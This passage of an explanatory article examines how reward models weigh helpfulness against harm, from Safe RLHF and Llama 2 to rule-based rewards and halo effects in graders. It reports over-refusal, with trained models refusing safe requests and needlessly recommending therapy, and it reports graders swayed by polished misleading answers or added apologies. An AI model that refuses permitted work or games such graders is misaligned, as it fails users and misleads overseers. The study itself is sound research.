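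Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a reward model's scores would match the users' preferences. They wrote 360 requests designed to invite disempowering answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They used a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers to select the highest-scoring answer from increasingly large groups of these. The share of disempowering answers among those selected should have risen with group size if the model had scored such answers higher than others, and fallen if it had scored them lower.

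The share hardly changed, although it could have risen or fallen. So the reward model neither strongly favoured disempowering answers, as users' ratings might have suggested it would, nor reliably rejected them. The requests were artificial, and phrases such as "but you know best" sometimes swayed the language model that classified the answers. The flat result could mean that the reward model had learned opposing preferences that cancelled out, or that its training had taught it little about this kind of harm.

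## Reward models that score helpfulness and harm separately

When a reward model gives only one score, strong preferences about helpfulness and harm can cancel out. Suppose 90% of raters call answer A, the antidepressant plan, more helpful than answer B, and 90% also call it more harmful. By the Bradley–Terry formula, A scores ln 9, or about 2.2, higher than B on both helpfulness and harm. If the two are weighted equally, subtracting harm from helpfulness leaves a gap of zero, the same as for two answers that raters find equally helpful and equally harmful.

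Some developers therefore ask raters to score helpfulness and harm separately, and train a reward model on each. They can later change how much each counts without collecting new ratings. But this relies on accurate harm ratings, and a rater's overall impression of a response would distort those before training begins if it influenced both scores.

### What separate scores can repair

When a reward model gives a single score, the mix of training data determines how much weight helpfulness and harm each get. Suppose a developer trains one on 30 helpfulness labels and 10 harm labels for the same pair of answers. Answer A is favored by 27 of the helpfulness labels and one of the harm labels, or 70% of the total. The model therefore scores A 0.85 above B, even though 90% of the helpfulness labels favored A, 90% of the harm labels favored B, and nobody decided that helpfulness matters more. HH-RLHF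 has a similar imbalance, with about 2.7 helpfulness comparisons for every harm comparison.

With separate scores for helpfulness and harm, the developer sets the balance between them directly. Throughout the table, 90% of raters find A more helpful, and only the harm labels change.

| Raters who call A more harmful | Harm gap | A's lead at equal weights | A's lead if harm counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
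| 90% (harm judged on its own) | 2.2 | 0 | −2.2 |
| 60% (shared impression) | 0.41 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 50% (harm unnoticed) | 0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Doubling the weight on harm solves the problem in the top row. Scoring harm separately therefore works if raters see the harm but weigh it against helpfulness differently than the developer wants, or if their instructions told them to put helpfulness first. It does little in the other two rows because the harm score there contains little or no information about the harm.

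Weighting harm much more heavily wouldn't be a good fix for the middle row. Harm would have to count 5.4 times as much as helpfulness just to give A and B equal scores. On another pair, 80% of raters might prefer the more helpful answer while 60% correctly judge it slightly more harmful. With the same weight, that answer would score 0.8 lower than the other and be rejected.

The developer would also struggle to notice a drop in a harm figure from 90% to 60%, because most datasets label each pair only once. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculate that estimating one pair's split to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence takes 35 labels if the true split is 90–10 and 93 if it is 60–40. They recommend training on pairs with large, consistent score gaps instead. If those gaps come from a single score,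 this filter would tend to remove pairs in which helpfulness and harm cancel out.

### One reward model for both kinds of comparison

Bai and colleagues asked raters about helpfulness and harm in separate conversations but trained one reward model on all the raters' answers. They expected the two aims to conflict, and measured the conflict by training models on mixtures of 42,000 comparisons each, ranging from all helpfulness to all harm in steps of 10%.

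Reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance on harmlessness comparisons, and the reverse was also true. A model that has learned to favour whichever answer does what the user asked will prefer the answer that helps when a user asks how to rob a bank. Adding summarisation comparisons to the training data did not cause similar problems, so the difficulty comes from the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness rather than from combining tasks.

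Large models performed well when trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harm data. When Bai and colleagues made harm errors count ten times as much in training, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest model, with 13 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and by 1.5% in the largest, with 52 billion. They suggest that the model may first identify the kind of request and then score the answer accordingly.

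If so, a single score can cover both helpfulness and harm when a request is obviously malicious. But a sincere question about stopping an antidepressant looks like an ordinary request for advice, so the model would probably score the answers on helpfulness. The reward model also tended to overrate polished text. It chose correctly in 86% of cases on a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, but it was confidently wrong about three pairs, each time preferring a thorough-sounding answer with misleading information to an admission of ignorance. Anthropic's researchers had written the worst example, so it may have been unlike anything in the training data.

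Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) repeated the comparison with much smaller models in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*. They trained 54 reward models on HH-RLHF, some on helpfulness comparisons, some on harm comparisons and some on both. The models trained on both often did worse than the specialists, which were trained on only one. Of the test items that at least one specialist got right, the models trained on both got only 62% right on harm tests and 57% on helpfulness tests.

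These figures exaggerate the loss, because when two specialists have opposite biases, at least one of them will be right about almost every comparison. If one always scores refusals higher and the other always scores them lower, one of them must be right about every choice between a refusal and a full answer. The figures would then count a mixed model that got 62% of those choices right as keeping 62% of what the specialists had learned, although neither had learned to distinguish when a refusal is better.

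On tests built around superficially helpful but misleading answers, the harm specialists surprisingly beat the helpfulness specialists, for example by 74% to 23% on one set. But on an easy test of ordinary helpfulness, the harm specialists were right only 18% of the time. They may tend to pick the less attractive answer, which works whenever the attractive one is misleading. The first result is therefore not clear evidence that harm training protects a reward model from attractive bad answers.

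The researchers also examined the models' internal units and found that nearly half of those most active on helpfulness data were also among the most active on harm data. When they copied the activity of these shared units into a mixed model, its scores moved in opposite directions depending on whether the activity came from a helpfulness specialist or a harm specialist. This supports the idea that the two aims compete for the same units, at least in small models. Bai and colleagues' results suggest that this competition eases as models grow.

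### Llama 2's rule for when safety decides

In *Llama 2* (2023), Touvron, Martin and colleagues describe how Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety for its open chat models. They separated the two so that raters could follow more specific guidelines for each, and because a single reward model may struggle when helpfulness and safety conflict, since it has to tell malicious requests from innocent ones as well as good answers from bad ones.

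Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons. In the safety part, raters wrote requests meant to provoke unsafe answers, including unqualified medical advice, so the antidepressant plan would have been within scope. They chose the safer of two answers and labelled the answers safe or unsafe. Both answers were safe in 47% of the pairs that Meta kept, and both were unsafe in 35%. In the remaining 18%, the rater had chosen a safe answer over an unsafe one.

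Meta left out every pair in which the rater had chosen an unsafe answer over a safe one, reasoning that people would also prefer safer answers. This kept contradictory labels out of the safety model, but it also removed the pairs most useful for studying whether an answer's other qualities can outweigh a danger the rater has already marked.

The table shows how often each reward model agreed with raters' choices on comparisons that Meta had kept out of training.

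| Test comparisons | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, helpfulness | 63.2% | 56.2% |
| Meta, safety | 62.8% | 64.5% |
| Anthropic, helpfulness | 72.0% | 55.4% |
| Anthropic, harm | 71.0% | 74.7% |

Each model did best on its own subject, which Touvron and colleagues take as support for separation. But the helpfulness model's training data included some safety comparisons, which made it closer to a mixed model. The safety model's advantage in accuracy over it was modest, at 1.7 percentage points on Meta's safety test and 3.7 on Anthropic's.

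The two models come together in a rule that picks one score for each answer:

- If Meta has tagged the request as risky, or the safety score is below 0.15, use the safety score.
- Otherwise, use the helpfulness score.

On Meta's safety test, 89% of the answers that scored below the 0.15 cut-off were unsafe, but the cut-off caught only 55% of the unsafe answers. In one published example, a user asks how the masterminds of a Ponzi scheme set it up, and the model explains. The answer scored 0.21 for safety and 0.98 for helpfulness. Because its safety score is above the cut-off, the rule would give it 0.21 if the request had a tag and 0.98 if it didn't.

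A rule of this kind can magnify a small error in the harm labels. Suppose the antidepressant question has no tag, and answer A deserves 0.10 for safety and 0.95 for helpfulness. Under the rule, its reward is 0.10. If an impression shared by the raters raises the safety score to 0.20, the rule uses the helpfulness score instead, and the reward becomes 0.95. Separate scores protect against a bad trade-off here only if the safety score stays below the threshold.

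Meta went back to a single question for its final test of helpfulness. Raters saw answers from two models and said which was better, meaning "helpful while also being safe and honest". Their agreement ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement, depending on which models they compared. In a separate safety test, raters scored answers to hostile requests on a five-point scale that covered both safety and helpfulness, with the lowest two points reserved for safety violations. Agreement was higher, between 0.70 and 0.95. The clearer emphasis on safety may have helped, but agreement also depended on the models and was lower for those that often broke the safety rules.

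### A reward, a cost and a limit

*Safe RLHF*, from Peking University, goes further and treats harm as a limit on what the model may do. It argues that asking raters about helpfulness and harm separately frees them from having to resolve the tension between the two. One reward model learns from the helpfulness comparisons in the usual way. A second, called the cost model, learns from the harm comparisons and from labels that mark each answer as safe or unsafe.

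For each pair, the cost model's training penalty is

−ln σ(C₁ − C₂) − ln σ(s₁C₁) − ln σ(s₂C₂)

Here C₁ is the cost of the more harmful answer and C₂ the cost of the other. The function σ turns a score difference into a probability by the Bradley–Terry formula, and s is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term pushes the more harmful answer's cost above the other's. The remaining terms push the costs of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. If both answers are unsafe, both should have positive costs, so the less harmful one is no longer treated as harmless.

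Training then looks for the highest average reward that keeps the average cost within a limit. To enforce the limit, the researchers use a Lagrange multiplier, an adjustable weight written λ:

maximise (average reward) − λ × (average cost + d)

The constant d sets how strict the limit is, and the model meets it when average cost + d is zero or less. After each round of updates, λ rises if the model is over the limit and falls if it is under. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also take images, multiplies λ by exp(αλJ) at each step, where J is the current excess over the limit and α controls how fast λ changes.

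Developers don't have to guess the right weight in advance, because λ changes with how harmful the model's answers are. In the opening example, A and B tie when λ is 1. If the model produces too many harmful answers, λ might rise to 2, which puts B ahead by 2.2. Once the model is safe enough, λ might fall to 0.5, which puts A ahead by 1.1.

However, the adjustment depends entirely on measured cost. If a shared impression makes the harm labels for appealing answers too low, the cost model will learn to underestimate their harm, and the average cost will look acceptable when it isn't. λ will then fall, so the method will apply a smaller weight to a harm gap that is already too small.

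The researchers tested the method on Alpaca-7B, a small model that gave harmful answers to 53% of their test requests before the training and 2.5% after three rounds of it. Human judges' ratings imply that the final model would beat the original in about 89% of comparisons on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. Many of the test requests came from safety datasets or were deliberately provocative, so the results are weaker evidence about everyday questions.

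They also ran the most direct comparison of one label with two. They had raters give only an overall choice between answers from the first round, then trained a model on those choices by the conventional method. Helpfulness improved notably, but harmlessness improved much less than it did with separate labels. When researchers spot-checked a tenth of the work, they approved less than 80% of the overall choices, compared with at least 90% of the separate judgments.

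This is evidence against the strongest form of the shared-impression explanation. If perceived helpfulness had kept raters from noticing harm, their separate harm labels should have missed it too, and the resulting model should have been little safer. Raters evidently knew more about harm than their overall choices showed, as we would expect if they were trading harm off against helpfulness. A weaker shared impression could still have affected the separate labels, although first checking responses against categories of harm may have reduced its influence.

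The trial changed both the question and the training method. Part of the benefit came from the adjustable λ, because combining the two scores at a fixed weight did worse than the full method. The researchers tried seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and even the moderate weights, 1 and 2, gave smaller improvements than the full method. GPT-4 judged these comparisons. Ji and colleagues had earlier reported higher reward and lower cost from a similar method, but they measured both with reward and cost models, which would share any error in the labels.

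### What models learn from harmlessness labels

Separate labels also fail if raters have only poor answers to choose from. Chehbouni and colleagues found that most of the preferred "harmless" responses they checked in HH-RLHF were harmful or failed to answer, and they also tested what models learn from such responses. They chose three older models, GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B, because these had no earlier safety training to confuse the results. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on raters' choices without a separate reward model.

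The researchers trained one version of each model on only the helpfulness comparisons and another on the full dataset. They then tested both versions on XSTest, which mixes dangerous requests with safe ones that look dangerous.

| Model | Unsafe requests refused, helpfulness data only | Unsafe requests refused, full data | Safe requests refused, helpfulness data only | Safe requests refused, full data |
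|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.1% | 61.2% | 0.1% | 33.7% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.4% | 44.2% | 0.1% | 16.0% |
| OPT 2.7B | 1.0% | 62.5% | 0.1% | 26.0% |

The harm comparisons taught the models to refuse, but the models refused safe requests more than a third as often as unsafe ones. The researchers counted phrases such as "I'm sorry" as refusals, so some of these were confused answers in which the model apologised for not understanding the question. The models produced some nonsense because they learned from raters who preferred it to abuse. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's answers after training on the full data, compared with 0.1% after training on helpfulness alone.

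The models also picked up associations from the requests. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the harm conversations, while "old" and "young" were more common in the helpfulness ones. After training on the full data, GPT-2 refused 92% of safe requests that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 30% of those that mentioned young people. Removing every conversation whose request contained one of 50 identity terms cut GPT-2's refusals of safe requests from 34% to 23% but barely affected Pythia.

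Raters may have correctly picked the less harmful of two harmful responses every time, but models trained on their labels still learned a poor standard for a safe answer. The problem spread beyond Anthropic because Meta used the same harm comparisons to help train Llama 2's safety model. Tanwar and Atanasova counted more than 28,000 downloads of HH-RLHF a month as of October 2026, and more than 500 public reward models trained on it.

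### Newer ways to set the balance

Research since 2025 has mostly kept the separate labels and changed how training uses them. One concern is that Safe RLHF limits only the *average* cost. If nine refusals each have a cost of −2 and one dangerous plan has a cost of 10, the average is −0.8, which satisfies a limit of zero. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF also doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model will meet its limit, and proposes a method that meets it with high probability. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the moving λ with a fixed penalty.

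These guarantees apply to the cost model's scores. If raters gave the antidepressant plan too low a harm rating, a model could meet the limit with near certainty and still recommend the plan.

Other methods let developers adjust the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness after training. In *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) trained four versions of a model on PKU-SafeRLHF. One learned to be helpful, one learned to be harmless, and the other two learned the opposites from the same comparisons with the winners and losers swapped. Subtracting the unhelpful model's parameters from the helpful model's gives a set of changes that make a model more helpful, and the same method works for harmlessness. A developer can add the two sets of changes to a base model in any proportion within seconds. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment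 via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model writes each answer.

Liang and colleagues compared their method with Safe RLHF and found that the results depended on the starting model. The table gives GPT-4o's average ratings.

| Starting model | Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
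| Llama-3.1-8B | Safe RLHF | 5.9 | 8.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Preference vectors | 6.1 | 8.0 |
| Mistral-7B | Safe RLHF | 3.4 | 8.5 |
| Mistral-7B | Preference vectors | 5.0 | 7.4 |

With Mistral, Safe RLHF's extra safety came with a large loss of helpfulness, which Liang and colleagues attribute to excessive caution. Setting λ automatically therefore doesn't guarantee a sensible balance. Both methods used separate labels, so the comparison can't show whether these are better than an overall choice. It also can't show whether the labels were right. Besides GPT-4o, Liang and colleagues used the Safe RLHF project's reward and cost models as judges, and those had been trained on the same dataset.

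### The case for one overall judgment

Over-refusal is the main practical argument against scoring harm separately. When answers are compared only on harm, a refusal is very likely to win. On XSTest pairs in which the model should have answered a safe request, Tanwar and Atanasova's harm specialists ranked the right answer above the refusal only 6% of the time.

Early in their project, Bai and colleagues found that some of their models recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed even slight displeasure. They concluded that training had put too much weight on harmlessness, where a simple refusal gets a high score, and too little on helpfulness. They partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary requests.

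Bai and colleagues also blamed the rating task. Because raters in the harm conversations always continued from the *more* harmful answer, the data rarely showed a skilful reply to a user who persisted with a harmful request. The researchers wanted an assistant that could act like a hostage negotiator, explaining what was wrong with a request and perhaps talking the user out of it. They planned to have raters choose the best possible answer instead, which is close to asking for an overall preference. But when they had earlier asked raters to provoke the model and pick the *least* harmful answer, some found the task confusing and made mistakes.

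Meta's results suggest that over-refusal is mainly a problem for harmless requests that sound dangerous. Touvron and colleagues held the helpfulness data fixed and increased the safety data in steps. Average helpfulness scores stayed level, and even with all the safety data the model wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary requests. It wrongly refused a much larger share of 210 innocent requests that contained alarming words, such as one for a recipe for "Christmas Crack". When asked for jokes for a comedy roast, a model trained with 1% of the safety data gave an insult about someone's mother, while the model trained with all of it refused and gave a short lecture on kindness. The refusal scored 0.93 for safety and 0.38 for helpfulness, compared with 0.05 and 0.65 for the insult.

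A rater making an overall choice could see that a rude joke at a roast does hardly any harm. Separate reward models also read the request, so they could in principle learn this too. But combining their scores with a fixed weight makes the same tradeoff between help and harm for every request, whereas a person can decide that a small risk is worth taking to help a patient in trouble but not to help with a prank.

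Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed 100 influential papers that cite the HH-RLHF work and found that half treated a loss of helpfulness as necessary for safety. They object that much of this loss comes from crude objectives and bad data, and argue that safety should count as part of an answer's quality. For example, a model that refuses an innocent question because it mentions an ethnic group is less helpful without making anyone safer.

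The objection is strongest when the person at risk is the user. Someone who follows the antidepressant plan and falls ill has not received much help, so calling the plan "helpful but harmful" may give its confident tone too much credit. The objection is weaker for a request such as how to bribe an official, where the answer may serve the user perfectly and harm other people.

An overall choice is no better protected against a shared impression, though. A rater who finds the antidepressant plan reassuring will choose it under either system. But only separate labels give the developer a harm rating to compare with a pharmacist's.

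## Changing the rating task and the source of harm labels

Separate scores for helpfulness and harm still depend on the quality of the harm labels. Developers can try to improve those labels by changing the rating task, having a language model judge harm, or giving less weight to choices that look unreliable. How well each remedy fits depends on why raters chose as they did.

### Splitting and reordering the questions

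In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) tested how the layout of a rating task affects the labels. They had 917 Americans label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language, and randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the task.

| Version of the task | Labelled hate speech | Labelled offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
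| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

Raters reported both faults least often when the two questions shared a screen. Asking about each fault separately probably makes people look for it, whereas someone who has ticked one box on a shared screen may feel they have finished with the tweet. Kern and colleagues suspect the shared screen is the most common layout in practice, because it takes fewer clicks.

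If raters tend not to notice harm, these results support asking about it separately and early. When people went through all the tweets twice, they reported less of whichever fault came second, possibly because they were tired. The trial is weaker evidence about whether one impression shapes both ratings, because hate speech and offensive language are both faults, and the tweets offered no help that could make them seem less hateful. The tweets also had no agreed correct labels, so some of the extra reports may have been mistaken.

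If raters have already read the whole answer, one impression of it can shape both their harm judgment and their overall choice, even when the form asks about harm first. A form could instead ask what would make an answer dangerous before showing one. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar step in DeepMind's training of Sparrow, a chatbot that could search the web. Raters said whether a reply ought to cite evidence before they saw any replies. In 7% of 631 turns, they wanted evidence and Sparrow gave none, and in about half of those cases they changed their minds after reading the reply. They may have realized that evidence was unnecessary, or the reply may have led them to drop a reasonable requirement.

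Having different people rate helpfulness and harm stops a rater from matching one rating to the other, but it may do little else, because each person can still rely on an overall feeling about the answer. Skagerlund and colleagues found that average risk and benefit ratings were just as strongly linked when separate groups gave them. Written guidelines can also protect the wrong rating. Those in *Safe RLHF-V* tell raters to ignore safety when they score helpfulness, which keeps harm out of the helpfulness score. To stop helpfulness from influencing the harm score, the harm rater would need an instruction to ignore helpfulness, or a version of the answer without its attractive parts.

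Requiring raters to quote the harmful passage addresses unnoticed harm most directly, because they have to find the passage before they can quote it. It also helps researchers tell the explanations apart. A rater who quotes "take no more tablets from tonight" and still gives a low harm rating saw the instruction, but may not know why it is dangerous. Quoting works less well when the harm comes from something the answer left out, such as a warning about withdrawal.

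More time should help raters who miss harm because they are rushed. It might also weaken a shared impression, though experiments on time pressure have produced conflicting results on whether haste makes people rely more on their feelings. An "unsure" option helps raters who lack the knowledge to judge. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option changed the pattern of answers dramatically. Sparrow's raters could choose "unsure", and the researchers left those ratings out when they calculated how often the model broke its rules. If raters were unsure about the antidepressant plan, it would be better to have a pharmacist judge it than to leave their ratings out, because the answers that ordinary raters can't judge may be the most dangerous.

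These changes would only make the harm label more accurate, so that the developer could decide how much weight to give it. They would not alter a choice that the rater made deliberately or under instruction.

### Asking whether an answer broke a named rule

A rater asked "How harmful is this?" has to decide what counts as harm. Glaese and colleagues replaced that question with 23 short rules, including "Do not make statements which are threatening" and one on medical advice.

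Raters did two separate tasks. In one, they picked the best of several replies. In the other, they received one rule, tried to make the chatbot break it, and said whether they had succeeded. The researchers trained a preference model on the choices and a rule model on the judgments about rule-breaking. Given a conversation and a rule, the rule model estimates the probability that the chatbot broke the rule.

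To compare specific rules with a general one, the team collected 1,078 conversations and had two new raters judge each against every rule, including a general rule against harmful statements. The raters' agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.53 on whether the chatbot had broken any specific harm rule and 0.37 on whether it had broken the general rule. Models also learned more from labels for specific rules. When shown one violation and one non-violation, a model that received the rule along with the conversation identified the violation 85% of the time, compared with 77% for a model that judged harm in general.

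This fits Sokolowska and Sleboda's finding that feelings guide people's general judgments of risk more than their specific ones. But higher agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, and the researchers had no independent measure of harm. The specific rules also left out some harms, which appeared in at least 19 of the conversations that people checked for any kind of harm.

People who tried to make the finished Sparrow break a rule succeeded in only 8% of conversations, but training had not reduced violations of the medical advice rule. Glaese and colleagues suggest this was because Sparrow often found convincing web pages to support medical answers and because they had collected less data on this rule. They also suspect that many raters who chose between replies had never done the rule task and "may unknowingly pick rule-breaking responses", which would be a case of unnoticed harm. Training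 on those choices alone made the chatbot more popular and made it break more rules.

Even accurate rule labels can have little influence on the final score. When Sparrow chose between several possible replies, it scored each one as follows:

score = P × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)^(1/n)

P is the preference score converted to a number between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for an average reply, and each q is the estimated probability that the reply follows one of the n rules. Suppose answer B is average and follows all 23 rules, so it scores 0.5. Answer A's preference score is 0.85 higher, which makes its P 0.70. If the rule model gives A a 10% chance of following the medical rule and a 100% chance of following each of the other 22, the part in brackets comes to 0.90 and A scores 0.63. A still beats B, and it would lose only if its chance of following the medical rule fell below about 0.04%, because the formula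 spreads the effect of one broken rule across all 23.

### A revised form for the antidepressant question

A developer could combine several of these changes in one form. For example, someone could first list the actions that each answer recommends, leaving out the friendly introduction and the tips on sleep. One rater would then judge harm, a second would score helpfulness, and ten others would make the overall choice.

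| Step | Rater | Question | Entry for answer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harm rater, who has seen only the request | What would make an answer dangerous? | "Telling them to stop suddenly" |
| 2 | Harm rater, who now sees the plain list | Does it tell the user to stop a prescribed medicine without tapering? (Yes, no or unsure) | Yes |
| 3 | Same | Quote the instruction and rate the harm from 0 to 3 | "Take no more tablets from tonight"; 3 |
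| 4 | Same, who now sees the full answer | Rate the harm again | 2 |
| 5 | Helpfulness rater | How well does it do what the user asked, ignoring safety? (0 to 3) | 3 |
| 6 | Ten others, who see both answers and the entry from step 3 | Which answer is better overall, and did you follow your own judgment or the guidelines? | Four choose A |

The first three steps deal with unnoticed harm. If the harm rater answers "unsure" at step 2, the form goes to a pharmacist. The drop from 3 to 2 at step 4 could be spillover from the answer's warm tone and useful tips. It could also be reasonable if the full answer contains something that lowers the risk, such as symptoms that should send the patient to a doctor. The developer would therefore need to check what the plain list left out.

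Without the form, seven of the ten raters chose A, giving it a lead of 0.85. When the form shows them the quoted instruction and its harm rating, three of them switch to B, which then leads by 0.41. Those three had probably missed or underrated the danger. The four who stay with A have seen the warning. Their answers to the second half of step 6 help show whether they made a deliberate trade-off or followed instructions about what to prioritize, although people don't always know why they chose as they did. Whichever response the raters choose, the developer keeps the harm rating of 3 to train a separate harm model.

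Filling in the form takes far more work than a single click. A developer could use it on a small sample of medical requests to see which explanation fits best, and then use only the steps that made a difference.

### Having a model check the rules

Language models can answer narrow questions about a response much more cheaply than people can. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022), a model compared responses using a written list of principles. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, object that principles such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leave the definition of harm to the model. Their method, developed at OpenAI, breaks a detailed policy into true-or-false statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response criticises the user".

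A grader model reads each answer and estimates the probability that each statement is true. The researchers then calculate the reward:

total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Each φ is one of the grader's probabilities (or a combination of several), and each w is a weight. To set the weights, the researchers had a model write good and bad answers to about 6,700 requests. They then adjusted the weights so that, wherever possible, the better answer in each pair scored at least 1 point higher than the worse one. People labelled only 518 answers, which the researchers used to refine the grader's instructions.

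Suppose the grader estimates a 0.90 probability that the statement "the response tells the user to stop a prescribed medicine suddenly" is true of answer A, and a 0.05 probability that it is true of answer B. If A leads by 2.2 on helpfulness and the statement has a weight of −3.8, B comes out ahead by about 1. If A's confident tone misleads the grader into lowering its estimate for A to 0.40, A comes out ahead by about 0.9. Spillover in the grader's judgments would therefore distort the comparison in the same way as spillover in a rater's.

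Mu and colleagues compared this method with training on helpfulness alone and with training that added harm ratings from experienced raters. Members of the research team judged the models' answers without knowing which model had produced them.

| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests answered | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
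| With human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The combined score is an average that falls sharply if either figure is low. The model trained with rule-based rewards scored highest because it refused fewer harmless requests, but the model trained on human ratings was safer. On 790 unsafe requests from real users, an outside safety classifier passed 95.2% of answers from the rule-based model and 98.8% from the model trained on human ratings.

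The results therefore don't show that a model judges harm better than people do. The first model that Mu and colleagues trained on human ratings refused every harmless request in their test because the data contained too few examples of bad refusals, and they fixed the data before making the comparison. Their clearest example of rater error came from a lack of knowledge. When users mentioned self-harm, some raters preferred answers that gave an American suicide hotline number, which wouldn't help people in other countries.

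Rules let developers set the balance between helpfulness and harm themselves, so they suit cases where raters make a trade-off the developer doesn't want or follow the wrong priority. They catch harm that raters miss only if someone has written the relevant rule. The policy in this experiment covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, so the antidepressant plan would probably have passed. The grader also has to be capable. The largest judged 94% of statements correctly, and the smallest only 44%.

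In a more recent example, *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) averages a reward model's score with a check by GPT-5-mini on whether the answer refuses a harmless request. If a developer had classed the antidepressant question as harmless, both answers would pass that check, and their ranking would depend on the reward model's score. The paper also has a five-point scale for the severity of refusals, on which Answer B might count as a partial refusal because it offers a safer alternative to what the user asked for.

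### Halo effects in model graders

Model graders can have halo effects too, though the best evidence comes from marking essays, not judging harm. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured how strongly a grader's marks for different qualities correlated after controlling for essay quality and grader strictness. In the fairest comparison, 11 models and trained people marked the same two sets of English essays. On the first set, the remaining correlation was 0.19 for the typical model and 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human markers. On the second, it was 0.37 for the typical model and 0.53 and 0.59 for the human markers. Sunkavalli considers the comparison unsettled because the figures vary considerably with the method of calculation.

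In a further test, marking each quality in a separate call to the model cut the typical leftover correlation from 0.31 to 0.16. The model has no memory of its other marks, but it reads the same essay each time. About half of the halo therefore seems to come from giving the marks together, and the rest could come from the overall impression the essay gives. If people are similar, using separate raters would remove only part of a halo. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its graders judge one criterion at a time for this reason.

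*Safer or Luckier?* (2025) tests safety graders more directly by adding an apology, a citation or an offer to help with something else to an answer. The offer is meant to test for a halo effect, since it makes the answer look more helpful without removing any harm. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), the experiment found that superficial features, particularly apologies, could flip graders' safety preferences by up to 98%. A halo effect may not be the cause, because safe refusals often begin with an apology and a grader may have learned to treat "I'm sorry" as a sign of safety. Under either explanation, the antidepressant plan could be rated safer if it opened with "I'm sorry you're having such a hard time with these tablets."

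A model's overall preference may hide harm just as a person's can. In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), model graders gave an overall preference and separate preferences on five qualities, including safety. Style scores correlated perfectly with overall scores, while most of the tested models received nearly identical safety scores. Those models may have been equally safe, or the graders may have failed to detect the differences.

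Graders are also more reliable on some questions than others. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that graders agree fairly often on whether an answer to a violent request is a refusal, but much less often on whether answers are safe. Rating the antidepressant plan requires a judgment about safety, because the plan contains no violence and is not a refusal.

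A task design that suits people may not suit models. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on the tweets from the earlier trial with people. Asking about both faults together had led people to label 6.0 percentage points fewer tweets offensive, but it led the models to label 2.7 points more of them offensive when that question came first. Models gave similar labels when they repeated the same task (agreement of 0.91), but agreement fell to 0.76 when the design changed, and their agreement with the human majority was 0.54. A developer who ran the same grader several times could easily mistake its consistency for accuracy.

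### Giving less weight to doubtful choices

Developers can also keep the rating task unchanged and correct the data afterwards. The simplest way is to drop inconsistent raters. Ghafouri and colleagues report that this would reverse the majority verdict on 18.6% of harm requests, although the true figure may be nearer 11%. They also recommend choosing the fix to suit the problem, such as excluding answers from people who have no opinion and rewriting the question when raters misunderstand it.

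Dropping inconsistent raters removes noise, but it can also strengthen an error that the remaining raters share. Suppose 100 people compare the antidepressant answers and 20 of them choose at random, ten for each side. The other 80 favor A by 60 to 20 because they all find the plan reassuring. Removing the random voters raises A's log-odds lead from 0.85 to 1.10. Filtering helps with unnoticed harm only if the raters who miss the danger are also the inconsistent ones.

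Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, propose discounting individual choices instead of whole people. They multiply the score gap in the Bradley–Terry formula by β, which represents how closely a choice follows the rater's real preferences. Developers usually give every choice the same β. Horter and colleagues have a language model estimate the probability D that a bias influenced each choice, and then set

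β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

Here θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. When β is close to zero, the formula treats the choice almost as a coin toss, so the choice has little effect on the scores.

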